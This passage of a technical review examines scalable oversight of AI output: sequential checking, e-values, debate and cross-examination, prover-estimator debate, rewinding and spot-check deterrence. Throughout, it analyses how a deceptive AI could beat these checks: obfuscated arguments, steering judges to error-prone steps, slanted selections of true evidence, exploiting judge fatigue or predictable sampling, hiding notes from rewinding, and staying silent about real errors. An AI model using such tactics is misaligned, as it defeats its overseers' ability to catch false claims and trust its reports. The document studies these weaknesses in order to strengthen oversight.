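where *e* is the effort spent on the check, *ξ* is the judge's expertise and access to tools, and *ℓ* is the amount of material the judge has to read and keep in mind. The function *f* rises or stays level with more effort or expertise, and *r* does the same with more expertise. With the earlier targets and *q* = 0.20, sharing 20 units of effort equally among the checks allows reviews of 2 to 4 checks, while 180 units allow 2 to 10. The shortest review stays at two, so extra effort only makes longer reviews possible.

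The range of workable lengths can shrink to one. For the multiplication check, Zhang and colleagues assume 120 units of effort, an *a* of 0.99, and targets of 5 per cent for false acceptance and 10 per cent for false rejection. Four checks could let through 6.5 per cent of false claims, six could reject more than 10 per cent of true ones, and only five meet both targets. Zhang and colleagues chose the formula and its values for illustration and did not fit them to data. Their comparison with a one-shot check uses the same formula.

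*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents an economic model of people checking AI output, in which splitting effort across rounds is less important. Several rounds of checking behave like one check with an adjusted detection rate and cost. Suppose effort *x* in a round misses an error with probability exp(−α*x*), where α measures how productive the effort is. If the worker divides a total effort *s* equally among *T* rounds, the chance of missing the error every time is exp(−α*s*/*T*) raised to the power *T*, which equals exp(−α*s*) for any number of rounds. But this calculation covers only wrong output that the worker fails to catch. Dividing the effort does harm once a hurried check can also reject correct output.

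*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) found that false rejections can build up quickly when language models review an AI agent's steps before the agent carries them out. Under one rule, a single rejected step was enough to reject the whole sequence. On 31 error-free retail sequences, one model rejected 16.1 per cent at a length of one step, 35.5 per cent at two, 54.8 per cent at three and 93.5 per cent at five. Independent errors at the one-step rate would have led to 58 per cent being rejected at five steps.

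The extra chances to fail therefore explain only part of the rise. The same model rejected 80.6 per cent of the five-step sequences when it judged each as a whole, so the longer sequences were probably harder to judge by either method. The sample is small, and a model does not tire as a person does, but the result still suggests that reliability measured on single checks may not hold in a long review.

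### A schedule with 100 requirements

One of the paper's examples cannot work within its budget. An AI system proposes a conference schedule of ten sessions and claims that it contains no conflicts. Each session has one requirement, that its speakers and room are available. Overlapping sessions also must not share a room or a speaker, which adds two requirements for each of the 45 pairs of sessions and brings the total to 100.

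The organiser, who acts as judge, writes the list of requirements before questioning the system, so the system cannot influence it. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, that pair of entries fails a correct check whatever the system replies.

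A random draw finds a single conflict only once in 100 rounds, so *q* is 0.99. If the organiser's check is 90 per cent reliable, it could pass a faulty schedule 99.1 per cent of the time in any one round. Reducing false acceptance to the 5 per cent target takes 332 passed checks, but the budget is 20 rounds. Because a faulty schedule could survive all 20 rounds 83 per cent of the time, the protocol rejects every schedule that gets that far, good or bad. This rejection is almost no evidence that the schedule is faulty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software could tell users whether a rejection came from a failed check, an unusable reply or a lack of rounds.

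A larger budget would not fix this review. If each check has a 90 per cent chance of being executed correctly, the chance of executing all 332 correctly is less than one in a thousand trillion. If botched checks count as failures, a sound schedule will almost surely fail at least one. To accept at least 80 per cent of sound schedules while meeting the 5 per cent target, the organiser could botch no more than about one check in 1,300.

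Allowing some failures before ending the review would not guarantee that the organiser could tell a faulty schedule from a sound one. With checks that are 90 per cent reliable, a faulty schedule could pass 99.1 per cent of its checks and a sound one only 90 per cent. The organiser needs either much more reliable checks or checks that each cover more of the schedule.

### Counting evidence when a review may stop early

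A judge who keeps asking questions until the answer seems convincing is like a researcher who collects data until the result is significant. An ordinary statistical test limits errors for a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false result. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

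The judge's hidden record avoids this problem with a running count. The count starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by

1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *q*)).

The judge accepts when the count reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the target for false acceptance, so a 10 per cent target gives a threshold of 10. In the example with the slow decline, the first pass raises the count to 4.7 and the second to 22, so the judge accepts after two checks. In the scheduling review, each pass multiplies the count by only 1.009. After 20 passes the count is 1.2, and the threshold is 20 because the target is 5 per cent.

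*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) explains counts of this kind as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets everything every round that the claim will pass. A pass pays out at the rate above, and a failure loses it all. If the claim is false, it passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), so the gambler's money does not grow on average.

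Such a gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 10 dollars would have more than one dollar on average, which the odds rule out. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. It holds whenever the gambler stops, so a judge can stop when tired, bored or interrupted without pushing false acceptance above the target.

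To calculate the probability that the claim is true, which is different from the count, the judge needs the acceptance rates and the odds that the claim was true before the review. In the two-check review, the judge accepts at least 96.9 per cent of true claims and at most 4.5 per cent of false ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at least 21. If half the claims are true, an accepted claim is at least 95 per cent likely to be true.

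The count lets judges stop a review and resume it at any point. A judge who goes to lunch after one pass can come back and continue from a count of 4.7, and so can a successor, even one who looks at the count before deciding whether to go on. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) show in *Safe Testing* that error guarantees of this type generally still hold when the decision to run another test depends on earlier results.

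But the count doesn't restore the judge's memory, and a successor who doesn't know that the client signed revision C may fall below the limits on *c*. In the two-check example, if the second check is counted as though *c* were 98.4 per cent, the true figure could fall to 66 per cent before false acceptance exceeded 10 per cent. Weaker checks leave less room for such a drop. In the 11-check review with *q* at 0.80, if reliability fell to 70 per cent for the last five checks, the limit on false acceptance would rise from 9.1 to 12.7 per cent.

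Zhang and colleagues hold the judge's background knowledge and tools constant throughout the review, so their model can represent forgetting only as a lower *c*. They do not analyse changing the values of *c* partway through, so their analysis covers an unplanned break only if the original values were low enough for a judge returning from one.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives a way to use a threshold below 1/*δ* by committing to a maximum number of rounds. The judge may stop sooner, but extending the review past that maximum after a break might lose the error guarantee. An organisation that expects handovers would do better to keep the threshold at 1/*δ*, which allows extra rounds as long as its reliability limits cover them.

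Ramdas and colleagues warn against letting a count of this kind fall to zero, which they call "betting the farm", because no later evidence can raise it again. Here, a single failed check sets the count to zero. Immediate rejection makes sense if the judge has found a real error, but the judge may have misread a table.

A gentler rule, which Zhang and colleagues do not use, could cut the count to a fifth after a failure. To keep the bet fair, a pass in the two-check example would then multiply the count by about 4.0, instead of the 4.7 under the strict rule. A claim could recover from one failure with three passes, and the 10 per cent limit on false acceptance would still hold. With reliability steady at 98.5 per cent and four rounds available, the limit on false rejection would fall from 3 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. However, a judge who has found a genuine error would have to keep questioning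 the system.

The guarantee covers one review of one unchanged claim. If the system revises its answer after a rejection, the new review has its own chance of error. If each review has at most a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false version, the chance that at least one of five successive false versions is accepted could be as high as 50 per cent.

### Reliability after every possible dialogue

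The model's main weakness is that the limit *c* must hold after every dialogue that could have led up to the check, against every strategy the system might use. A system could answer truthfully and still make the check harder, for instance by citing the right steel grade in a page of nearly identical tables. It might also save such replies for late rounds. Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring AI agents for a related pattern, in which an agent's output becomes more confident, easier to skim, longer or denser as its user shows signs of fatigue.

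An average success rate cannot establish the limit. Suppose a judge does every check perfectly on 98.5 per cent of false claims, but on the rest always consults the wrong drawings and passes everything. Putting the judge's average reliability of 98.5 per cent into the formula with *q* = 0.20 gives a less than 1 in 20 million chance of false acceptance after 11 checks. The true chance is 1.5 per cent, and more checks by the same judge would not lower it. Very small error limits from long reviews therefore deserve little trust unless there is good reason to rule out mistakes that persist from one check to the next.

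Planted errors can at least measure a judge's average reliability. An organisation would need 199 checks with known answers, and no mistakes, to show with 95 per cent confidence that this average is at least 98.5 per cent. To show the same for the eleventh check in a review, it would need 199 checks at that position. It would have to repeat the test for any new style of response that might affect the judge, and it could never test every possible dialogue.

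The paper's simulations use only language models, but Zhang and colleagues also propose a study with human judges. It would vary the number of rounds within a fixed budget and record each check, the evidence supplied and the reason for stopping. Independent assessors could then tell whether a true claim failed because the system left out evidence or because the judge made a mistake with the evidence provided.

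## Having the debaters pick the step to be checked

The organiser of the conference schedule needed 332 passed checks because a random draw rarely picks the one conflict. An opponent that has compared all the sessions can name the two that clash. Cross-examination relies on this knowledge. The first system writes out its whole argument, its opponent either accepts it or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

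In the 1,000-step bridge argument, a random sample of 20 steps includes the false step, number 618, only 2 per cent of the time. A capable opponent points the judge directly to it. If the judge checks it correctly 90 per cent of the time, the review catches the error 90 per cent of the time, after about two minutes of reading. Taking the majority of three independent judgements raises this to 97.2 per cent, for six minutes of reading in total. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the 97.2 per cent figure assumes that the judges share no systematic error.

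The opponent has to find the step where the error starts, because the judge compares a step only with its stated inputs. This limit keeps the judge's task small. Suppose step 618 overstates the strength of the steel and step 619 correctly divides that strength by a safety factor. The result of step 619 is wrong, but the judge would pass it because it follows from step 618. If the starting data are right and the conclusion is wrong, at least one step must fail the judge's check.

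Recursive debate takes ten choices to reach step 618. Cross-examination takes only one, but the first system has to write everything down.

Even when an argument is sound, the opponent can steer the judge to the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. If a judge is right only half the time on steps that involve an unfamiliar design code, an opponent that picks one of those steps defeats a sound argument half the time, however reliable the judge is on other steps.

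### Counting the bits a judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no values) a judge must read so that an honest debater who plays perfectly always wins. They represent the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

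Their proof uses cross-examination. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The opponent either accepts this record or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. In a circuit of *s* gates, that number takes log₂(*s*) bits to write. The judge reads it, then reads the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which adds three bits. The total is therefore at most

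log₂(*s*) + 3.

A circuit of about a million gates needs 23 bits, and doubling its size adds only one more.

The same method can spare the judge from reading a whole debate. The first debater writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would get from the transcript to a verdict, and the opponent may challenge one gate. The judge checks only that gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this idea to prove that the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which the number of bits the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the input's length. These problems form a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, in which the judge may also use a fixed table of advice for each input length.

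No judge could get by with reading much less. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* different places in the input, so a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires reading at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

The theorem's upper limit on how many bits must be read depends on the size of the circuit that does the judging. The paper therefore overstates the theorem when it concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 bits of reading, however hard the problem is. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the limit is 43 bits, which is still very few.

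However, the theorem measures the verifier's work in bits read, not minutes, and assumes the verifier makes no errors. To read a single bit, such as whether the client signed revision C, a person may have to find the approval sheet and recognise the signature. If a person has an independent 99 per cent chance of reading each bit correctly, the chance of reading all 23 correctly is 79 per cent. Software could look up the gate number, which would leave the person three bits to read and a 97 per cent chance of reading them all correctly.

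People also don't reason by following a published circuit, so an opponent cannot point to the faulty gate in a judge's thinking. The paper contains no experiment, and it leaves open how the result would change with human judgements, judges whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, or debaters with limited computing power.

### Steps that depend on human opinion

*Doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, extends cross-examination to steps with no single right answer, such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw. It is doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing and the judge has to settle only a small part of the computation.

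Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate the version of the protocol for answers that vary from person to person in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. At each step, the first system states the probability of a yes, such as a 75 per cent chance that a person would call the study flawed. Each system then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without being able to adapt it to the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. With a stated probability of 75 per cent, it records a yes if the result is 0.75 or less. For example, 0.3 and 0.9 add up to 1.2, which leaves 0.2, so it records a yes. Neither system can steer the recorded answer, which later steps build on.

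The opponent can stop the debate at any step by claiming that the stated probability is wrong. The judge then compares that probability with the share of yeses in a large sample of fresh human answers. If the two differ by at least 1/(4*d*), where *d* sets the precision, the opponent wins. Otherwise, the first system wins. If the opponent never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate.

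Small errors can go unchallenged at every step, so the method works only if they cannot add up to a different conclusion. If every stated probability is off by at most 1/*d*, the chance of a final yes changes by at most *K*/*d*, where *K* measures how sensitive the result is. Because *d* is at least 150 × *K*, the change stays below one percentage point. When *K* is 1, the permitted gap is 1/600, or about a sixth of a percentage point, so the proof needs about 20 million answers.

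Long chains of opinion need far more answers. Suppose the bridge argument holds only if people approve all 1,000 steps. If each step's chance of approval drops from 100 to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all of them pass drops to 37 per cent. *K* can be as high as 1,000 for such a chain, and the required number of answers grows with the square of *K*, so the minimum would be about 20 trillion. A step with a fixed answer, such as a steel grade, needs only one correct lookup.

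Fatigue could make an honest system lose. If the system correctly predicts that 75 per cent of rested raters will say yes, but only 74 per cent of tired raters do, the gap is six times what the proof allows. A practical version would presumably allow larger gaps, but it would still have to compare each prediction with raters who were as rested or tired as those the system was predicting.

### When nobody can find the flaw

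Writing out every step of an ordinary argument takes a lot of work. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a system submitting a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Engineers and scientists usually take larger steps. A single line of the bridge argument might report that the deck stays within its stress limit in a computer model, a result that rests on millions of calculations.

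Larger steps bring back the obfuscated arguments problem, in which neither system can locate the error. The standard example uses the product of two large primes. A quick test, available to both systems, shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest system claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and states that none contains a factor. The test shows that at least one of these statements is false, but the opponent cannot tell which. Whatever range the opponent picks, the dishonest system can split that range into ten smaller ones.

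Listing every trial division would expose the lie, but for a 600-digit number the list could run to about 10³⁰⁰ lines. The difficulty also arises outside number theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

If the opponent has to guess, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking step 618, so the review catches the error at most 0.1 per cent of the time. A random sample of 20 steps would catch it far more often. When the opponent guesses wrong, the judge sees only a sound step and cannot tell this debate from one in which the argument is true and the objection is baseless.

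### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate* does not require the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes, marks the estimate as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. After the last split, the judge settles one small claim directly.

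The prover is rewarded for finding inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose the estimator gives a subclaim a 60 per cent chance of being true, but its later estimates for the parts imply 90 per cent. If the prover had said that 60 per cent was too low, it earns a reward in proportion to the gap. If it had said 60 per cent was too high, it loses the same amount. In the last round, the human answer replaces the later estimates.

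Suppose the prover splits the bridge argument into ten parts of 100 steps, and neither system can identify the part that contains the error. The estimator can call the whole argument false and still give each part a 90 per cent chance of being sound, since one part in ten is wrong. The prover has no good way to pick an estimate that is badly off, so it will probably choose a sound part, for which the estimate is off by ten percentage points. After another split the estimate is off by one point, and after a third by a tenth of a point. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation, even though nobody has found the error at step 618.

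An honest prover can be sure of its reward only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*. Lower values are better. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so *ρ* is 4.

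The bridge argument does badly by this measure because it needs all ten of its parts to be sound, which makes *ρ* 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to *ρ* raised to the power of the number of levels of splitting. Three levels of ten parts give 1,000, the same as when an opponent picks parts at random. A *ρ* of 4 would give 64. If 21 documents recorded the steel grade and the argument used the majority answer, *ρ* would be about 1.9 for that step, because 11 of them would have to be wrong to make the answer wrong. The method therefore suits conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence and helps little with long chains of essential steps.

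False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, but true arguments also lose if the prover can find only unstable ways to make them. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, and the paper suggests having software check those separately. Its July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem. The new definition of stability allows subclaims to fail together, as they might if five drawings used the same faulty table.

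The limit on the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the correct answers. Developers would therefore have to hope that ordinary training finds one, and the paper reports no such training.

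The theorem also concerns average rewards over many questions, not the verdict in any one debate, so it better supports using these debates for training than using a single debate to decide whether to accept an output.

Mistakes by the judge do the most damage in this design, because the stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels of splitting, the rewards from all the earlier rounds total at most about a third of a point, while the human answer in the last round can move the result by a full point. A tired judge's mistake, such as opening last year's drawings, can therefore outweigh all the earlier rounds.

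### Winning with a slanted choice of truths

Cross-examination gives an opponent a reason to attack false steps, but not true ones chosen for their side effects. In Holland and colleagues' example, which also involves a bridge, a system has to show that the bridge is unsafe but also tries to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with accurate evidence chosen to point towards maintenance, and an opponent that challenged any of that evidence would lose.

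They study this in doubly-efficient debate, where the first system can nudge each stated probability up or down according to a hidden fact. Small enough nudges barely change its chance of winning. But the information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the nudge, until most of the fact can be recovered. They prove this but don't test it experimentally. The theorem assumes that the hidden fact is genuinely uncertain and that no step has a nearly certain answer, so it hardly applies to steel grades. The proof's own constants also guarantee only a tiny leak over 1,000 steps, so the result matters more for records with millions of steps.

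Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a consistent bias across a run of recent steps. The judge would then sample human answers for every step in the run. A longer run reveals smaller biases, but it has to exceed 256 steps before the test can detect biases small enough to be harmless to the outcome under the theorem. Cross-examination was meant to reduce the number of human answers needed, but by the paper's formula, a challenge to a run that long takes more than 500 times as many as a challenge to one step.

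The test also covers only the pattern of nudging that they analyse. In a free-text debate, a system could slant its choice of quotations or their order, and a judge who rules correctly on one bridge might still carry a false impression into the next case.

### Questioning one system from a saved state

All these debates need an opponent that argues for the right answer when the first system does not. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the AI systems can be trusted. Chen, Kalai and Xi had already removed the opponent for certain computations, but their method gave the verifier more work. Guan and colleagues reduce that work by restoring the model to an earlier state, which an organisation cannot do to a person.

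The system first fixes a complete record of the computation, including its claimed result for each human judgement or database lookup. It stores this record in an error-correcting code, which spreads the information so that a few readings can show whether the whole is close to a valid record. The verifier asks about one position, restores the system to the moment when it fixed the record, and asks about another. Because the system has no memory of the other questions, it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. The verifier then compares a random sample of the claimed results with those from the actual human or database.

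The theorem requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction *ε* of the outside answers change. A wrong result then needs more than that fraction of wrong answers, so checking answers at random soon finds one. The number of answers to check grows with 1/*ε*, not with the length of the computation. In a single run, a cheating system succeeds at most a third of the time, and repeated runs lower that chance. The proof holds however much computing power the system has, but it fails if the system can keep notes anywhere the verifier does not also restore. An AI agent that can write files or send messages would have many such places.

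Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits, with no human judge. A small classifier took six pixels at a time and predicted whether they showed a given digit, and the computation took a majority vote over many such views. They used 50 pictures and up to 67 million views. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 classifier outputs, regardless of the number of views. It became faster than running the whole computation directly at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took about an eighth as long. The system under review took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

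The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that this task requires it. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a verifier could estimate the majority without an AI system by sampling about as many views. They chose pictures for which the vote was already robust, and no adversary selected the pixels. They also treated saving and restoring the system as instantaneous, although restoring a large model takes time and the protocol does it before every question.

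Replacing the classifier with a person would bring back the problem of botched checks, because the verifier accepts only if every comparison succeeds. A judge who is 98.5 per cent reliable would get all 76 comparisons right only 32 per cent of the time, so an honest system would usually be at risk of rejection. The experiment used that many comparisons to get the chance of false acceptance below one in a trillion. The basic version, which allows a one-in-three chance of false acceptance, would need only six comparisons at a similar level of robustness, and the same judge would get all six right 91 per cent of the time.

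Rewinding also cannot help with the bridge argument. A single false step among the 1,000 changes the conclusion, so the argument is not robust, and the verifier would have to check every step.

### Less reading, more weight on each judgement

When a single step in an argument matters, the saving in human reading depends on the opponent being able to find that step. The table shows how often a review would confirm the error in step 618 for different probabilities that the opponent names it. Each of the three judges is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

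| Chance that the opponent names the false step | Confirmed by one judge | Confirmed by a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 45% | 48.6% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% (a guess) | 0.09% | 0.10% |

For comparison, one such judge who checks a random sample of 20 steps confirms the error 1.8 per cent of the time. An opponent that finds the false step in one debate out of 50 therefore does as well as the sample, and the judge reads only a twentieth as much. The rate of confirmed errors rises quickly as the opponent improves. If the opponent finds the step half the time, raising that to 60 per cent helps more than adding two judges.

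A mistake in the single check also matters much more than a mistake in one check among many. A judge who reads all 1,000 steps can misread one and still notice a contradiction later, but in cross-examination, misreading the disputed step decides the debate, and the judge sees nothing else that might reveal the mistake. Some of the time saved can be used to guard against this, for example by having three rested judges look up the steel grade separately.

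Giving the judge more time does not make the opponent better at pointing out errors. An organisation could plant false steps in otherwise sound arguments to estimate how often the opponent finds errors. The estimate would cover only errors like the planted ones and would provide little evidence about the opponent's motives. A system that points out every planted error might still not report a real one if it expected to gain more from silence than from winning the debate.

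## Random spot checks and how many to make

A judge who checks steps at random does not depend on an opponent to find or report a false step. These *spot checks* can be used to find faults, estimate how common they are, and deter an AI system from making false claims. Each purpose needs a different number of checks. No experiment on spot checks appears to have used debate judges, so the evidence comes from probability theory, game theory, a simulation, tests of language models and the screening of airport baggage.

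### Finding a fault

Suppose a judge samples *n* steps at random, a share *p* of all steps are faulty, and the judge recognises a faulty step with probability *d*. The chance of catching at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of steps are faulty and *d* is 0.9, 50 checks have about a 36 per cent chance of catching at least one fault. Raising that chance to 90 per cent takes 255 checks, and raising it to 95 per cent takes 332, the number of passed checks the conference organiser needed.

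Small samples are enough when faults are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling to check whether staff at AI companies still understand the research that AI systems do for them. The people responsible for a piece of work would explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If a quarter of all audits would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise four in five, 113 audits are needed instead of 90.

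Random sampling works worst for rare but severe faults. If one claim in 100,000 hid a dangerous fault and *d* were 0.9, it would take about 256,000 checks to have a 90 per cent chance of catching one, or more than 8,500 hours at two minutes each. Even a perfect judge would need about 230,000 checks. When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to look for warning signs as well. An organisation could also identify the kinds of claim that might do severe harm and check every claim of those kinds.

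### Estimating how common faults are

If *d* is 0.9, a judge who checks 50 random steps and finds no fault can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 6.5 per cent of steps are faulty. If tiredness has lowered *d* to 0.5, that limit rises to about 12 per cent, but the records look the same in both cases.

False alarms push the estimate the other way. If the judge flags a share *r* of the sampled steps, and flags sound steps with probability *f*, the estimated fault rate is

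(*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose a judge flags 29 of 1,000 steps, with *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.02. The raw estimate of the fault rate is 2.9 per cent, but the corrected estimate is about 1 per cent. Even with 1,000 checks, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be close to zero.

The estimate is valid only for a random sample. A judge who checks mainly suspicious steps will probably catch more faults, but can't use them to estimate how common faults are elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some cases at random, even if they choose the rest by risk. Auditors may drop a case chosen by risk after a first look, but they must finish checking the random ones.

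Random checks could also help when the opponent in a cross-examination stays silent about a real error. The organisers could have judges read random steps from arguments that the opponent accepted. The opponent would have missed or failed to report any errors the judges confirmed, and the frequency of such errors would show how far to trust its silence.

### Deterring false claims

Deterrence depends on the share of claims the judge checks, not on the number. Suppose a false claim gains an AI system *g* if the judge misses it and costs it *L* if the judge catches it, while an honest answer earns nothing and costs nothing. If the judge checks a share *s* of claims at random, honesty pays when

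*sd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If *L* is nine times *g*, the judge has to catch at least 10 per cent of false claims. That means checking about 11 per cent of all claims if *d* is 0.9, or 20 per cent if *d* is 0.5, however many claims there are.

Developers who use verdicts for training can set the penalty *L*. If a caught false claim and an admission of ignorance both score zero, then *L* is zero, and false claims raise a debater's expected score unless the judge catches all of them. If *L* equals *g*, the judge has to catch at least half. A judge with a *d* of 0.4 could not do that even by checking every claim.

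Penalties for honest claims that the judge wrongly flags also weaken deterrence, because honesty then costs something too. Allowing for false alarms, the judge must check at least this share of claims:

*g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*) − *fL*).

When *L* is nine times *g*, a judge who catches 90 per cent of false claims and flags 5 per cent of true ones must check about 12 per cent of claims. A tired judge who catches half of false claims and flags 30 per cent of true ones must check 43 per cent.

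A judge may still do better by accepting more false alarms. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 per cent increases detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without any gain in skill. By the formula above, this lowers the share to check from 59 to 31 per cent. To protect honest systems, a second judge could review each flagged claim before any penalty is applied, but this would take more human time.

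Fatigue can mean that spot checks deter false claims for only part of the day. Suppose *d* is 0.9 in the morning and 0.5 in the afternoon, and false alarms are negligible. Checking 11 per cent of claims all day deters false claims in the morning, but a system still gains by lying if it can predict that its claim will come up in the afternoon. Raising the afternoon rate to 20 per cent would remove that gain and bring the daily average to just under 16 per cent. Assigning claims to morning or afternoon at random, after the system has submitted them, requires fewer checks. The system then faces an average *d* of 0.7, so checking about 14 per cent is enough.

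### Why a check must be expected and competent

In an *inspection game*, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to carry out a costly inspection. If nobody broke the rule, the inspector would stop inspecting, and if the inspector stopped, the other player would gain by breaking the rule. So in equilibrium both players act at random. According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the violation rate in the basic game equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch. The inspection rate equals the gain from a violation divided by the punishment.

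Each player's behaviour therefore depends on the other player's payoffs. If an inspection costs 1 and a catch earns the inspector 20, the violation rate is 5 per cent. If the punishment doubles, the inspector checks half as often, so violations stay at 5 per cent. A judge who is free to skip checks whenever catches become rare could undo the effect of a stiffer penalty in the same way. This resembles habituation, though the model assumes deliberate calculation instead of fading attention.

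An inspector who commits to a plan in advance can avoid this outcome. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other player obeys the rule for as long as inspections remain. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms and still predicts legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions. These are mathematical results about players who understand the rules and calculate their interests, not experiments with people or AI systems.

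If a judge has a fixed daily quota of checks and an AI system can tell when it has been used up, nothing deters the system from lying until the next morning. Selecting each claim for checking independently, with the same probability, removes this safe period but makes the workload vary. At a rate of 11 per cent, a judge with 100 claims would usually have between 5 and 17 to check, so the organisation would need to allow extra time for busy days.

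Staff know that any piece of research may face a comprehension audit, but they don't know when. Auditors prepare without giving notice, then hold the meeting too soon for staff to catch up on work they never understood. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work but doesn't count against staff in performance reviews. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated advice.

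An expected check deters violations only if it is likely to detect them. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes the probability that an inspection detects a violation, and its payoffs give the same threshold as the formula for *sd* above. But inspection models do not always connect that probability to the inspector's workload. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that an earlier model divided limited resources among several parties but did not make the chance of detection depend on those resources.

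That connection matters when a judge's time is fixed. Suppose the judge has time to check 24 of 200 claims properly. With *d* at 0.9, the judge catches 10.8 per cent of false claims, just above the 10 per cent needed to deter lying when *L* is nine times *g*. If the organisation raises the target to 40 claims and the rush halves *d* to 0.45, the judge catches only 9 per cent and lying is worthwhile again. In general, more sampling weakens deterrence when *d* falls by a larger factor than *s* rises.

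Zhang and colleagues' effort formula does not show this reversal with the values they chose. Under the formula, even a check that receives almost no effort is about 93 per cent reliable, so dividing the same effort among more checks always raises the expected number of catches. A real judge who spends almost no effort on a check will probably do much worse.

### Sampling that only looks random

A system that can predict which claims the judge will check can put its false claims among those the judge won't check, even if the overall sampling rate is right. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested whether language models can choose the sample. They told four models to send about 1 per cent of customer requests to a person for review, choosing at random and ignoring the content. Each request carried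 a long random identifier.

GPT-6 Sol sent 9 of 1,008 requests, close to the target, while the other three models sent none, two and four. But GPT-6 Sol chose its requests by their identifiers. It picked five of the six requests whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. The other four all had low values in the last few digits of their identifiers. In a new set of 1,008 requests, it chose 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% and none of the other 990.

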